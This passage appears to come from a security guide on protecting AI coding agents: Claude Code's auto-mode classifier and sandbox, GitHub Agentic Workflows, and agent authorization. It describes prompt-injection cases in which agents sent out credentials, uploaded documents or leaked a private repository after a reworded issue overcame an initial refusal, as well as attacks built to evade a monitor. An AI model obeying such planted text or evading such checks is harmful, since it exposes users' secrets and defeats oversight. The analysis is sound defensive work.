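These figures date from an early version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default classifier now runs on Sonnet 5. The safety firm Apollo Research later built attacks to defeat the classifier, and the miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Because Apollo designed these attacks to evade detection, the 7% is not an update of the 17% miss rate for ordinary mistakes.

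### A team with 10,000 actions a week

Suppose a team's agents make 10,000 requests a week that reach the classifier, and that 0.1% of them would do harm. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for that share, so this is purely an assumption. The published rates then give:

Harmful actions: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

Expected misses: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

Harmless actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

| Assumed share of harmful actions | Harmful actions a week | Expected misses | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that were justified |
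|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.17 | 40 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The number of misses depends almost entirely on the assumption, while the number of needless blocks hardly changes. A team in the first row would have a miss about every six weeks, and 49 of every 50 blocks would be mistakes. Its developers could reasonably conclude that the classifier is useless and turn it off, even though it would be stopping five of every six harmful actions. Given the confidence interval above, the 1.7 in the middle row could be from about 0.9 to 3.

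When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds another way, and the user gets a prompt only after repeated blocks, so 40 needless blocks would cause fewer than 40 interruptions. In Manual mode, the same team could face up to 10,000 prompts a week. Answering them at five seconds each would take nearly 14 hours. If the developers were no more attentive than the paid testers, they would still miss between eight and nine of the ten harmful actions.

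Auto mode is therefore probably safer, as well as faster, for a team that approves everything by reflex. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be less safe for someone who actually reviews every action, and advises against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure.

### What the classifier cannot see

The classifier judges an action before it runs, mostly from the command's wording. But the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on how each project defines "clean". Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how much this matters, using other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier. On 682 tasks with a possible harm built in, that harm occurred in 14.8% of runs in auto mode and 19.7% of runs without any approval step. On 102 tasks in which a command's wording didn't reveal what it would do,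 the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, respectively.

Customers wouldn't get these same rates, because the tests used substitute models, and the runs without approval used a different harness. A fairer comparison comes from the researchers' own approval system, Caper, which they also ran inside Claude Code with the same models. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changed, and asks a model whether the user's request covers those changes. If not, it restores the earlier state. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the larger set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the smaller one. Caper can't retrieve data that has already left the machine, so it depends on a trial run with no internet connection.

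Auto mode did much better in a test of planted instructions that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test covered 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average in the same test, so the models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, which had almost none left to stop.

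In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute got the automatic modes of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run harmful code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

### Why the sandbox has to limit both files and network

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't judge intentions. The operating system enforces its limits on shell commands and on every program those commands start. It has two parts, which Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes:

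- **File isolation.** Commands can change files only in the project folder and any others the user adds. The standard settings still let them read most of the computer.
- **Network isolation.** Commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved sites.

The sandbox needs both file and network isolation. Without network isolation, an agent that follows planted instructions could send out the source code and any keys it can read. Without file isolation, it could alter files that other programs on the computer use, allowing it to escape the sandbox and regain internet access.

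A classifier can't replace these limits when a user unknowingly makes a harmful request, as a test at Anthropic showed. In February 2026, a member of its security team tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but told the agent to read the colleague's saved cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a system that compares actions with the user's wishes had no basis for blocking them. A network limit would have stopped the transfer regardless of who requested it. A rule against reading the credentials would have stopped the attack earlier, but a company using Claude Code has to add that rule itself because the standard settings don't include it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the pipeline design covered next,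 keeps secrets away from the agent.

An agent restricted to approved sites can still leak data through one of them. Anthropic's office assistant, Cowork, needed access to Anthropic's own service, and an outside researcher showed that a planted file could make the agent upload a user's documents to someone else's account there. Anthropic now checks whose account a request uses as well as where it is going. GitHub's firewall had the same weakness in the attack on its Copilot agent.

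A command running inside the sandbox can still delete the whole project folder. If a command fails there, Claude Code can by default retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual approval. Companies that want a firm boundary need to turn on the strict setting that prevents these retries.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and its engineers may work differently from a customer's. The same reduction would leave the team above with 1,600 prompts instead of 10,000. The developers would have more time to read each one, and most of the remaining prompts would concern actions that reach beyond the project, where review matters more.

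Codex, by contrast, turns its sandbox on by default, with the network off, and its automatic reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the workspace, as Wu and colleagues note. Claude Code by default reviews an agent's commands but does not sandbox them, so it is more likely than Codex to flag a command that deletes the wrong project file. Codex puts a firmer barrier between an agent and an unknown server, at least until a user switches to its Full Access mode.

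### Anthropic's position on its own default

Anthropic describes auto mode as "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". The researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on auto mode to Anthropic. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that the mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing traffic.

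That is a reasonable account of the technology, but the product's default settings don't fit it well. Anthropic turns auto mode on by default and leaves the sandbox off, so a developer who never opens the settings gets only the classifier. Anthropic's guide to the modes describes isolation as an extra layer for auto mode, not a requirement. The developer has probably read that the classifier outperforms manual review, but not that it belongs inside a sandbox. A company can correct this by turning the sandbox on in a settings file.

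### Sorting ten common actions into four tiers

Companies that write their own rules need some way to decide which actions deserve a prompt. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a review published in January, propose four tiers:

- **Silent:** reading within the project.
- **Logged:** changes to project files, which appear in an activity feed.
- **Confirmed:** shell commands, network requests and access to other projects.
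- **Blocked:** access to credentials and changes to the system.

The table applies the tiers to ten actions and compares them with Claude Code's auto mode under its standard rules.

| Action | Tier | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | Silent | Runs |
| Edit a source file | Logged | Runs |
| Edit the project's list of MCP servers | Logged | Goes to the classifier |
| Run the project's tests | Confirmed | Runs under a saved rule, or goes to the classifier |
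| Install a package the project already lists | Confirmed | The classifier normally allows it |
| Fetch a public web page | Confirmed | The classifier normally allows it |
| Read a file in another project | Confirmed | Asks the first time, then follows the user's answer |
| Deploy to production | Confirmed | The classifier blocks it unless the user clearly asked for it |
| Open the project's file of passwords and keys | Blocked | Runs |
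| Change the commands that run when a terminal opens | Blocked | Goes to the classifier |

The scheme is stricter than auto mode about credentials, which is justified because many of the incidents so far depended on a key that an agent could read. It is too lenient about the list of MCP servers, which is a project file but can start a program. The tier that requires confirmation is too broad because it treats a test run and a production deployment alike. Maloyan and Namiot recognise that too many prompts cause fatigue, but their tiers would still produce many. The sign-in task from the first section would need four confirmations, two for test runs and one each for the ticket and the pull request.

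A sandbox would let a company move test runs to the logged tier, because a sandboxed test that goes wrong can do little damage outside the project. The company could then move edits to the MCP list up to the confirmed tier, where prompts would be rare enough for someone to read them. The sign-in task would then need only two confirmations, both for actions that reach another system.

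## GitHub Agentic Workflows, a design that keeps secrets from the agent

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents in build pipelines, where they do the same tasks as the agents that leaked keys in Guan's demonstration. But its designers assumed that an agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, so most of the protections don't depend on the model's judgement. GitHub released a first preview in February 2026 and made the system generally available on 28 October, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

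### How small success rates add up

The best models now resist nearly all planted instructions. In the Trajectory Labs test described earlier, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time even without auto mode's classifier. Even that low rate leaves a risk, because anyone can make repeated attempts by filing issues in a public repository.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

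1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.09% | 1% | 9% | 59% |

The second row is only a rough guide. If each model faced all 720 attempts in that test, 0.09% amounts to an average of less than one success per model, and a different set of scenarios could easily have given a rate several times higher.

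Real attempts aren't independent either. A model that refuses a text once will probably refuse it again, so filing the same issue 100 times is less likely to work than the formula predicts. An attacker who rewords the text after each refusal, as researchers did in the GitLost test described below, may succeed more often than the formula predicts. A company that leaves an agent running on a busy public repository should therefore expect an attack to succeed at some point, even with a very good model.

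### Three layers around the agent

A company describes each workflow in a text file. The settings at the top specify what starts the agent, what it may read and which changes it may propose. The rest of the file contains instructions in plain English. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub workflow with added restrictions.

The restrictions are needed because all the programs in an ordinary GitHub job share one machine and can usually see the same keys. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that this is convenient for scripts that do the same thing every time, but dangerous for an agent that may do something unexpected after reading a stranger's text. GitHub therefore assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse even the channels it is allowed to use.

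GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes three layers of protection:

- **Substrate.** The agent runs in its own container on a virtual machine. The operating system separates it from three trusted containers, which hold a firewall, a proxy for the language model and a gateway for MCP servers.
- **Configuration.** The compiled settings determine which components run, which of them can communicate, and which credentials each one receives.
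- **Planning.** The compiler divides the work into stages with different permissions. The agent can read and make proposals in one stage, and ordinary code carries out approved changes in a later one.

Each layer limits the damage if one above it fails, but not if one below it fails. An attacker who breaks out of the container through a flaw in the operating system may defeat the other two layers. Similarly, if a company's settings give the agent's tools a token for every repository, the planning layer won't remove it.

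**Credentials.** The agent's container holds no secrets. The agent sends its language model requests to the proxy, which adds the key. It gets GitHub data through the gateway, which keeps the credentials for the MCP servers and runs each server in a separate container. This separation is meant to block the method Guan used to get credentials from GitHub's Copilot agent. However, GitHub warns that the model proxy doesn't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in its container. An attacker's code there might use the model at the company's expense, though it couldn't copy the key.

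**Network.** All outgoing traffic passes through the firewall, which allows only listed sites. A company can add individual addresses or ready-made groups to the list, such as the registries for Python packages.

**Files.** The agent sees the machine's own files, mostly read-only, with empty folders covering selected locations. This keeps secrets from the agent only if GitHub has covered every location where a secret might be. A completely empty container would be safest, but coding agents need compilers and other installed programs. GitHub decided against installing them all a second time, partly because the firewall would then have to allow more sites.

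The agent has no write access to GitHub. To post a comment, for example, it calls a tool that only records the request. After the agent stops, ordinary code checks the recorded requests against the types and numbers the company allows, such as at most three pull requests, and removes unapproved links and apparent secrets. A second AI agent, which also has no write access, then looks for leaks and malicious code. A separate job makes the changes only after these checks. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a job that creates issues may write issues but not pull requests.

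### How the filter decides what the agent may read

GitHub added another protection that controls what reaches the agent in the first place. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, written by the research group behind the system, describes a filter that ignores the wording of a text. It considers who wrote the text and whether one of the project's maintainers has endorsed it. The levels, from most to least trusted, are:

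| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Merged | Code and pull requests that the project has accepted |
| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Text by outside contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Text by people with no previous connection to the project |
| Blocked | Text by users the company has banned |

The company sets a minimum level, and the gateway removes everything below it from the results of the agent's GitHub tools. An attacker can't get past this filter by rewording an issue, which is a big advantage over the content filter in Goel's experiment. For public repositories, the minimum is "approved" unless the company changes it. GitHub explains that private repositories have no minimum by default, and that setting it to "approved" would make no difference because everything in them already counts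 as approved. If an employee pasted a customer's words into a private issue, they would therefore reach the agent at either setting.

The filter also depends on the maintainers' accounts. If an attacker takes over one of those accounts, the attacker's comments count as approved.

### What happens to one malicious issue

Suppose a company uses an agent to label new issues in a public repository and post a first reply. A stranger files an apparent bug report that also tells the agent to collect any keys it can find, send them to an outside server, flood the repository with comments and give users false advice. The model follows all of these instructions.

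| Protection | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Check on who starts the agent | By default, runs started by people without write access | Runs on strangers' issues, if the company allows them |
| Cleaning of the issue's text | Links to unapproved sites, HTML tags, notifications to other users | Instructions in ordinary sentences |
| Integrity filter | At the default level, a stranger's text that the agent fetches | The same text, if the company lowers the level |
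| Container without secrets | Theft of the keys for the model and for GitHub | Access to any code and data that the agent's tools can read |
| Network allowlist | Sending data to the attacker's server | Traffic to approved sites |
| Limits on changes | The flood of comments, and any type of change the company hasn't listed | One reply containing false advice |
| Check by a second AI agent | Whatever that model recognises as harmful | Whatever looks plausible to it |

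The first and third protections could stop this attack before the model reads anything, but the company has to relax both for the agent to do its job. GitHub suggests "unapproved" as the minimum level for sorting community issues. Many customers reporting their first bug would fall below that, so a company that wants to answer them has to choose "none". GitHub advises having someone review the output of a workflow at this level before the output takes effect.

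The protections in the middle rows are more reliable. The agent doesn't have the keys, whatever it reads, and the limit on comments applies however persuasive the attacker is. A company that relaxes the filter therefore loses some protection but is still much safer than Cline was when its issue agent had a shell and shared a cache with the publishing job.

Companies can also weaken the design without noticing. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections don't cover workflows that give an agent direct write permission or add custom jobs. Strict mode blocks the compilation of any workflow that gives the agent write permission, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. Custom steps still need their own security review.

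### Harm within the rules

The false advice passes the checks because posting one reply is what the company asked the agent to do. A reply might tell customers that they can ignore an important update, and they could reasonably take it as the company's view. No check on the number, format or destination of comments would catch that. GitHub acknowledges this remaining risk in the specification and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

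An agent that may propose code could submit a change with a subtle flaw. A second AI agent checks the proposed change, and by default it uses the same model service as the first, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. It has different instructions and also sees the purpose of the workflow, so it may notice something the first agent missed. But both agents may miss the same problems, and an attacker's wording could carry over into the proposal and influence both. A company can make a shared mistake less likely by choosing a different model for the check or adding conventional security scanners.

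After that, the company depends on the person who reviews the pull request. According to GitHub's February 2026 guidance, a workflow cannot approve or merge pull requests itself. If a busy reviewer accepts the flawed change, the integrity filter will give it the highest level of trust, "merged", and other agents may then rely on it. Because the filter bases trust on people's approval, a careless approval is more harmful than it used to be.

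The third possibility is that the agent puts private data into a permitted reply. In July 2026, researchers reported doing this.

### GitLost

The security company Noma published the attack on 6 July under the name GitLost. The workflow its researchers tested started when an issue was assigned. It read the issue's title and text, could post a comment in reply, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones (Levi, *GitLost*). The researchers filed an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned it, the agent fetched an introductory file from a private repository and posted the contents as a public comment.

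The attack used Noma's own repositories, so no company lost data. The model first refused the planted request but complied after the researchers reworded it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a model that could be manipulated.

GitHub's design protected secrets as promised. The agent leaked no key and contacted no unapproved server. But GitHub claims that its six layers "prevent agents from leaking private data" and that it removes all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Its diagram defines private data as secrets and credentials, while Willison's test also covers private files. An agent that can read private files and post in public still meets all three conditions.

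Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights described the workflow as misconfigured. Both descriptions are partly right. GitHub explains that an agent can't read other private repositories unless a company adds a token that allows it. With that token, the agent is allowed by default to read every repository the token covers. One extra setting restricts the agent to the current repository. That would be a better default, because a company may add a broad token for one purpose without realising that a public workflow can now use all of it.

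The default integrity level for public repositories should also make the attack harder today, because it keeps strangers' issues out of the agent's search results. It helps less if a company has lowered the level to serve new customers, or if its staff approve issues in bulk.

GitHub treated the problem as one of configuration. According to Forkast, it updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable set-up but issued no CVE or security advisory. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't documented the flaw, so the update probably came after that article. As with Guan's findings in April, users who already had a vulnerable set-up got no advisory telling them which setting to check.

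### Other repairs since the first preview

GitHub fixed two other weaknesses in March 2026, while the system was still in preview. Public repositories that used one form of login were exempt from the integrity filter, so untrusted text could get past it. GitHub removed the exemption. It also removed Trivy, a security scanner, from its own pipeline after attackers compromised the scanner's supply chain, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026).

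The October specification addresses a risk similar to the one at Cline. Agents can save notes for later runs, so an agent that has read a stranger's text might leave a harmful note for an agent doing more trusted work. GitHub now keeps a separate store for each integrity level so that trusted runs don't read notes from less trusted ones.

The October release also added stronger isolation for private data. Rojas reports that agents can run in very small virtual machines, with enclaves designed to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories. GitHub still described the virtual machines as a preview in November. The enclaves address the kind of leak that Noma demonstrated, although Rojas doesn't connect the two. Establishing how well they work will take independent tests.

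### What the protection costs

The direct cost is modest. In GitHub's billing example, six runs of an agent that sorts issues cost $2.57 for the language model, or about 43 cents each. One of the six stopped when it reached its spending limit, so a company can't assume that every run will finish. The default limits are $10 per run and $50 per workflow per day. Machine time costs extra, and the second AI agent and the separate write job add to it.

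Setup takes more care than with an ordinary agent. The company has to list the sites, tools and types of change each workflow needs, and recompile after editing any of these settings. GitHub notes that edits to the plain-English instructions take effect on the next run without recompiling. Reviewers who check only the compiled file could therefore miss a change to what the agent is told to do.

The agent also loses some abilities. In the sign-in example from the first section, the agent submitted its fix and then saw the results of the automatic checks. Under GitHub's design, the pull request isn't created until the agent has stopped, so if a check fails, someone has to start another run. The integrity filter may hide a useful bug report from a newcomer, and the cleaning step may remove a link that the agent needs to understand a problem.

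The second AI agent's check can also raise false alarms and time out on large changes, both of which GitHub lists as known problems. By default, the workflow stops if the check finds a threat or fails to finish. This is safer, but developers who keep losing legitimate work may be tempted to turn the check off, which takes a single setting.

A company can reduce some of these drawbacks by choosing settings for each task. An agent that only applies labels needs no internet access beyond the defaults and no permission to comment, so it can safely read strangers' issues. An agent that edits code can wait until an employee has marked an issue as approved. The company can also require a person to approve the final changes before the write job runs.

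### Fixing the plan before reading

GitHub's compiler fixes the outer plan in advance, including the stages and the types of change. Within its own stage, the agent can still decide what to do next after each thing it reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) proposes the stricter approach of fixing the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. That data can then supply information for a step but can't add a new step.

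A fixed plan for the GitLost workflow might have been to read the issue, write a reply and post it. That plan would not have included fetching a file from a private repository, so the issue's text could not have caused the fetch. The reply could still have been misleading.

A fixed plan works less well for the sign-in test. A plan could include a step such as "fetch the ticket named in the comment", much as a parameterised query leaves a space for a surname. But nobody could write the later steps in full before reading the ticket, because the ticket determines what the code should do. Fixed plans therefore suit jobs with predictable steps better than open-ended programming, where they would leave more tasks unfinished or send them back to a person.

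GitHub is working on a method that restricts the flow of information instead of the plan. It attaches labels to data, as GitHub Next explains, and compares them whenever the agent reads or writes. Two kinds of label matter:

- **Integrity labels** record how far the system trusts a piece of text. The existing filter uses these.
- **Secrecy labels** record where data came from. An agent that has read a private repository would carry that repository's label, and the system would refuse to let it write anywhere that lacks the same label.

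The secrecy rule would have blocked the GitLost comment no matter how the model interpreted the issue, because a public page doesn't carry the private repository's label. Unlike a fixed plan, the rule would also let the agent choose its own steps. When GitHub Next described the method, the system tracked secrecy labels but didn't yet enforce them. A similar project, FIDES, uses labels to control agents.

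Enforcing the rule would also block some legitimate work. A company might want an agent to summarize its private development notes for customers and publish the result. The labels alone can't distinguish an approved summary from a leak, so someone with the right authority would have to release the text. Until GitHub enforces such a rule, the simplest protection is to deny access to private repositories to any agent that posts in public.

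## Whose rights an agent uses when it calls an internal tool

An agent that serves many employees has to verify who is asking before it can apply that person's permissions. In October 2025, the security company AppOmni found that outsiders could bypass this check in ServiceNow's software, which many large companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. The flaw, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, let outsiders direct a company's internal agents while posing as any employee whose e-mail address they knew.

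### How BodySnatcher worked

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from other programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The other program has to identify itself with a secret, and ServiceNow has to match the person writing to an employee's account. AppOmni found that both checks were weak in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents:

- **The program.** ServiceNow shipped the same unchanging secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact any company where these connections were active.
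- **The person.** ServiceNow matched the sender to an account by e-mail address alone, without asking for a password or a second login step.

AppOmni considered the risk from these two mistakes fairly small until agents were involved. At worst, an outsider could have sent IT support a message in an employee's name. But ServiceNow also supplied an example agent that could create records in any table, including those for users and their roles. In AppOmni's demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator had this agent create a new account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the outsider, still posing as the administrator, could give it in the same conversation.

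The model followed a request from someone whom ServiceNow's software had identified as an administrator, so this wasn't prompt injection. Limiting the agent to the user's own rights wouldn't have helped, because a real administrator is allowed to create accounts.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts for customers, according to the advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. ServiceNow also replaced the secret and removed the example agent. It published the advisory on 12 January 2026, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and told CyberScoop it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. AppOmni says hosted customers need to do nothing, but according to ServiceNow's description in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), hosted customers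 with unusual configurations received their updates separately.

AppOmni warns that customers can build equally powerful agents and equally weak connections themselves. It recommends requiring a second login step whenever ServiceNow links an outside sender to an account, reviewing each agent before use, and switching off unused agents. AppOmni sells a product for protecting ServiceNow agents, and its claim that this was the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far is hard to check. Its advice is sound, though, and the second login step matters most because it would have stopped the impersonation regardless of what the agents could do.

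### Three ways to give an agent access

Once a company can reliably identify the person asking, it has to decide whose rights the agent uses. It can have the agent use a service account, which belongs to a program, for everyone. It can let the agent use each person's own login or key. Or it can issue a delegated token, a credential that lets the agent act for a named user within that user's rights.

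| | Shared service account | User's own credential | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything the account can open, whoever is asking | Everything the credential opens for the user | What the user may open, within any limits set for the agent |
| What the log records | The service account | The user, as if the user had acted in person | The user and the agent |
| How the company ends access | It disables the account, which stops the agent for everyone | It changes the credential or removes the user's rights, which also affects the user | It cancels one agent's access for one user |

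In Goel's scenario, a company-wide assistant used a shared account, which let employees ask about repositories they weren't allowed to open. A company can program the assistant to check each user's permissions first, but the protection then depends on the assistant instead of the systems that hold the data. Shared accounts also tend to outlast the people who set them up. According to an older edition of GitHub's documentation, an installed app stays in place when the person who installed it leaves the organisation. A service account still makes sense for a job that has no user, such as a nightly scan of all the company's code.

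Coding agents on laptops often use the developer's own credentials, which makes it hard to work out who did what. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes the same difficulty on shopping sites. If an agent signs in with a customer's password, the session contains no record of the agent, and its actions appear in the logs as the customer's.

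*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that an agent act through delegation, using a token that names both the user and the agent, rather than impersonate the user. Delegation requires the agent to have its own identity. Microsoft (2026) says its Entra Agent ID, which provides such identities, became generally available in April 2026. With separate identities, a company can switch off one faulty agent without locking out its users.

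Identifying an agent doesn't by itself limit its access. Standard delegated tokens can record a whole chain of agents that pass work to one another, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that these tokens don't automatically reduce the rights at each step. A company could therefore keep excellent records of an agent and still give it far too much access.

### From 400 repositories to one

Suppose an engineer may read three repositories and asks an agent to fix a bug in one of them. The agent's service account may read 400, including the engineer's three. Call the set of repositories the user may read U, the set the agent may read A, and the set the task needs T. The safest access that still allows the work is what all three sets have in common:

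effective access = U ∩ A ∩ T

For the engineer, that is one repository. The table also includes an administrator who asks for the same fix and may read 500 repositories, including all 400 open to the agent.

| Arrangement | Engineer | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account (A) | 400 | 400 |
| User's own credential (U) | 3 | 500 |
| Delegated token without a task limit (U ∩ A) | 3 | 400 |
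| Delegated token with a task limit (U ∩ A ∩ T) | 1 | 1 |

With the shared account, the engineer can use the agent to reach 397 repositories they couldn't open directly. Limiting the agent to the user's rights (U) removes that extra access and, with it, the confused deputy problem. The limit on the agent's own rights (A) lets the company keep some repositories away from the agent even when an administrator is using it. The task limit (T) removes access that the user and the agent may both legitimately have but that this job doesn't need.

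Without a task limit, a delegated token gives the engineer's agent as much access as the engineer's own credential would. It gives the administrator's agent access to 400 repositories, the same as the shared account. The task limit therefore matters most for people with the broadest rights.

When an app acts for a user, GitHub already limits it to the permissions that both have. If the app may access repositories A and B, and the user may access B and C, GitHub gives the app a user token for B only. If the user can only read B, the app can only read it too, even if the app has write permission. A company still has to set the task limit itself.

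If the task needs a repository that the engineer may not read, the intersection excludes it and the agent can't finish. This is the right result, because someone with authority over access should decide whether to grant it. The calculation also treats all repositories alike, so the one it leaves accessible could be the company's most valuable.

As with the sign-in test, T is hard to determine before the agent starts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that choose a token's permissions by comparing the meaning of the permissions with that of the task. That choice may depend on a model, which could get it wrong. The survey also covers tokens with a cryptographic safeguard that lets an agent pass on fewer rights than it received but never more. The safeguard prevents rights from being expanded later but can't correct a first choice that was too broad.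 It is probably safest to fix the limit based on the user's request before the agent reads anything else, or to have the user pick the repository from a list.

### How authorization works in MCP

The MCP standard has its own rules for giving an agent access to a server. They build on OAuth, the sign-in standard mentioned earlier, and use "scopes", which are named permissions such as reading files. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the version of 28 July, access to a ticket server would work like this:

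1. **Refusal.** The client in the user's application sends a request without a token. The ticket server refuses it and indicates which authorization server handles sign-in. It should also list the scopes the client needs.
2. **Sign-in and consent.** The client opens a page in the user's browser, where the user signs in and agrees to the access.
3. **Token.** The browser returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must also present a secret that it created at the start, so anyone who intercepts the code can't use it.
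4. **One server.** When requesting the token, the client has to name the ticket server. The ticket server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it.
5. **No passing on.** If the ticket server needs data from another service, it must get a separate token for that service. It may not forward the one it received from the client.

Steps 4 and 5 limit what a careless or hostile server can do. If one token worked everywhere, a ticket server could use it to open the user's mailbox. Forwarding tokens also makes a service's records less reliable, because the service may be unable to tell which program is behind a request. After correcting for false alarms, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) estimated that about 0.54% of the 14,353 MCP servers it scanned, or roughly 78, forwarded tokens, so this mistake seems to be rare.

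The rules are less suited to limiting access by task. If an action needs a scope that the token lacks, the client should request a new token that includes both the earlier scopes and the new one. This avoids repeated sign-ins, but the token's access can only get broader during a session. An agent that needed write access for one job may still have it during a later job that only involves reading. To limit each task separately, a company would have to start a new authorization each time.

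Authorization is also optional in MCP, and these rules apply only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. Servers that run as local programs on the user's computer get their credentials from their environment, which is another case of ambient authority. The security vendor Tigera complains in *MCP's Auth Hardening* that agent identity, checks on individual requests, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. Tigera has an interest in finding gaps, but the specification does leave much of this to whoever runs the servers.

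Many operators have not yet applied the basic rules. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*.

| Protection | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unprotected servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was an internal customer database with more than 5,000 records that a company had exposed by mistake. The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. Those 119 aren't typical of companies, because the researchers couldn't test 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls. The most common flaws involved letting unknown clients register themselves, a method the July specification keeps only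 for compatibility with older systems.

### Control through the company's login system

If employees authorize each connector themselves, the company has little control over what they connect. An extension to MCP, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system through which employees log in to their work applications. The extension became stable in June 2026.

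The employee logs in once. When Claude needs the ticket server, for instance, it requests a signed statement from the identity provider, addressed to that server's authorization service. The provider checks the company's policy, such as which groups may use the server. If the policy allows the request, the provider issues the statement, and Claude exchanges it for an ordinary access token without showing the employee another consent page.

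The extension handles identity much more carefully than ServiceNow's faulty connections did. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the receiving service should recognise an employee mainly by a permanent identifier in the signed statement. The service may use an e-mail address to find an older account, but that address comes from the identity provider, not from whoever sent the message.

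The same page says that withdrawing an employee's access takes effect immediately. That seems too strong for tokens the employee's agent already holds. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* says only that companies can shorten token lifetimes so that access expires quickly. According to InfoQ (2026), the extension controls whether a user can connect to a server, and with which scopes, but doesn't inspect the requests that follow.

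Support was patchy in 2026. Okta was the first identity provider to offer it, and Claude and Visual Studio Code were the first clients, according to the Model Context Protocol project. Seven services, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma, offered it at launch. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that Claude's general release added Datadog, Notion and Slack.

Customers of other identity providers had to wait to use the extension. *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)*, an entry in Atlassian's public tracker, records that the company hadn't yet tested or documented the extension with Microsoft's Entra ID, which many large companies use. In August, the software company Zuplo reported, based on OpenAI's documentation, that ChatGPT's connectors didn't support the type of token exchange the extension relies on. On 10 November, Okta announced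 that its products for agents would also work with identity providers such as Ping, Descope and Oracle, according to クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026). A company that relies on the extension should therefore check that its exact combination of identity provider, agent and connector is supported.

### Planted text can still use the user's rights

A delegated token wouldn't prevent the leak in the first section's example, in which a customer's ticket leads the agent to paste private code into its reply. Even if the token covers only the repository containing that code, both requests pass every check because the engineer is allowed to read the code and answer the ticket. The log correctly identifies the engineer and the agent, but doesn't show that the customer's text prompted the reply.

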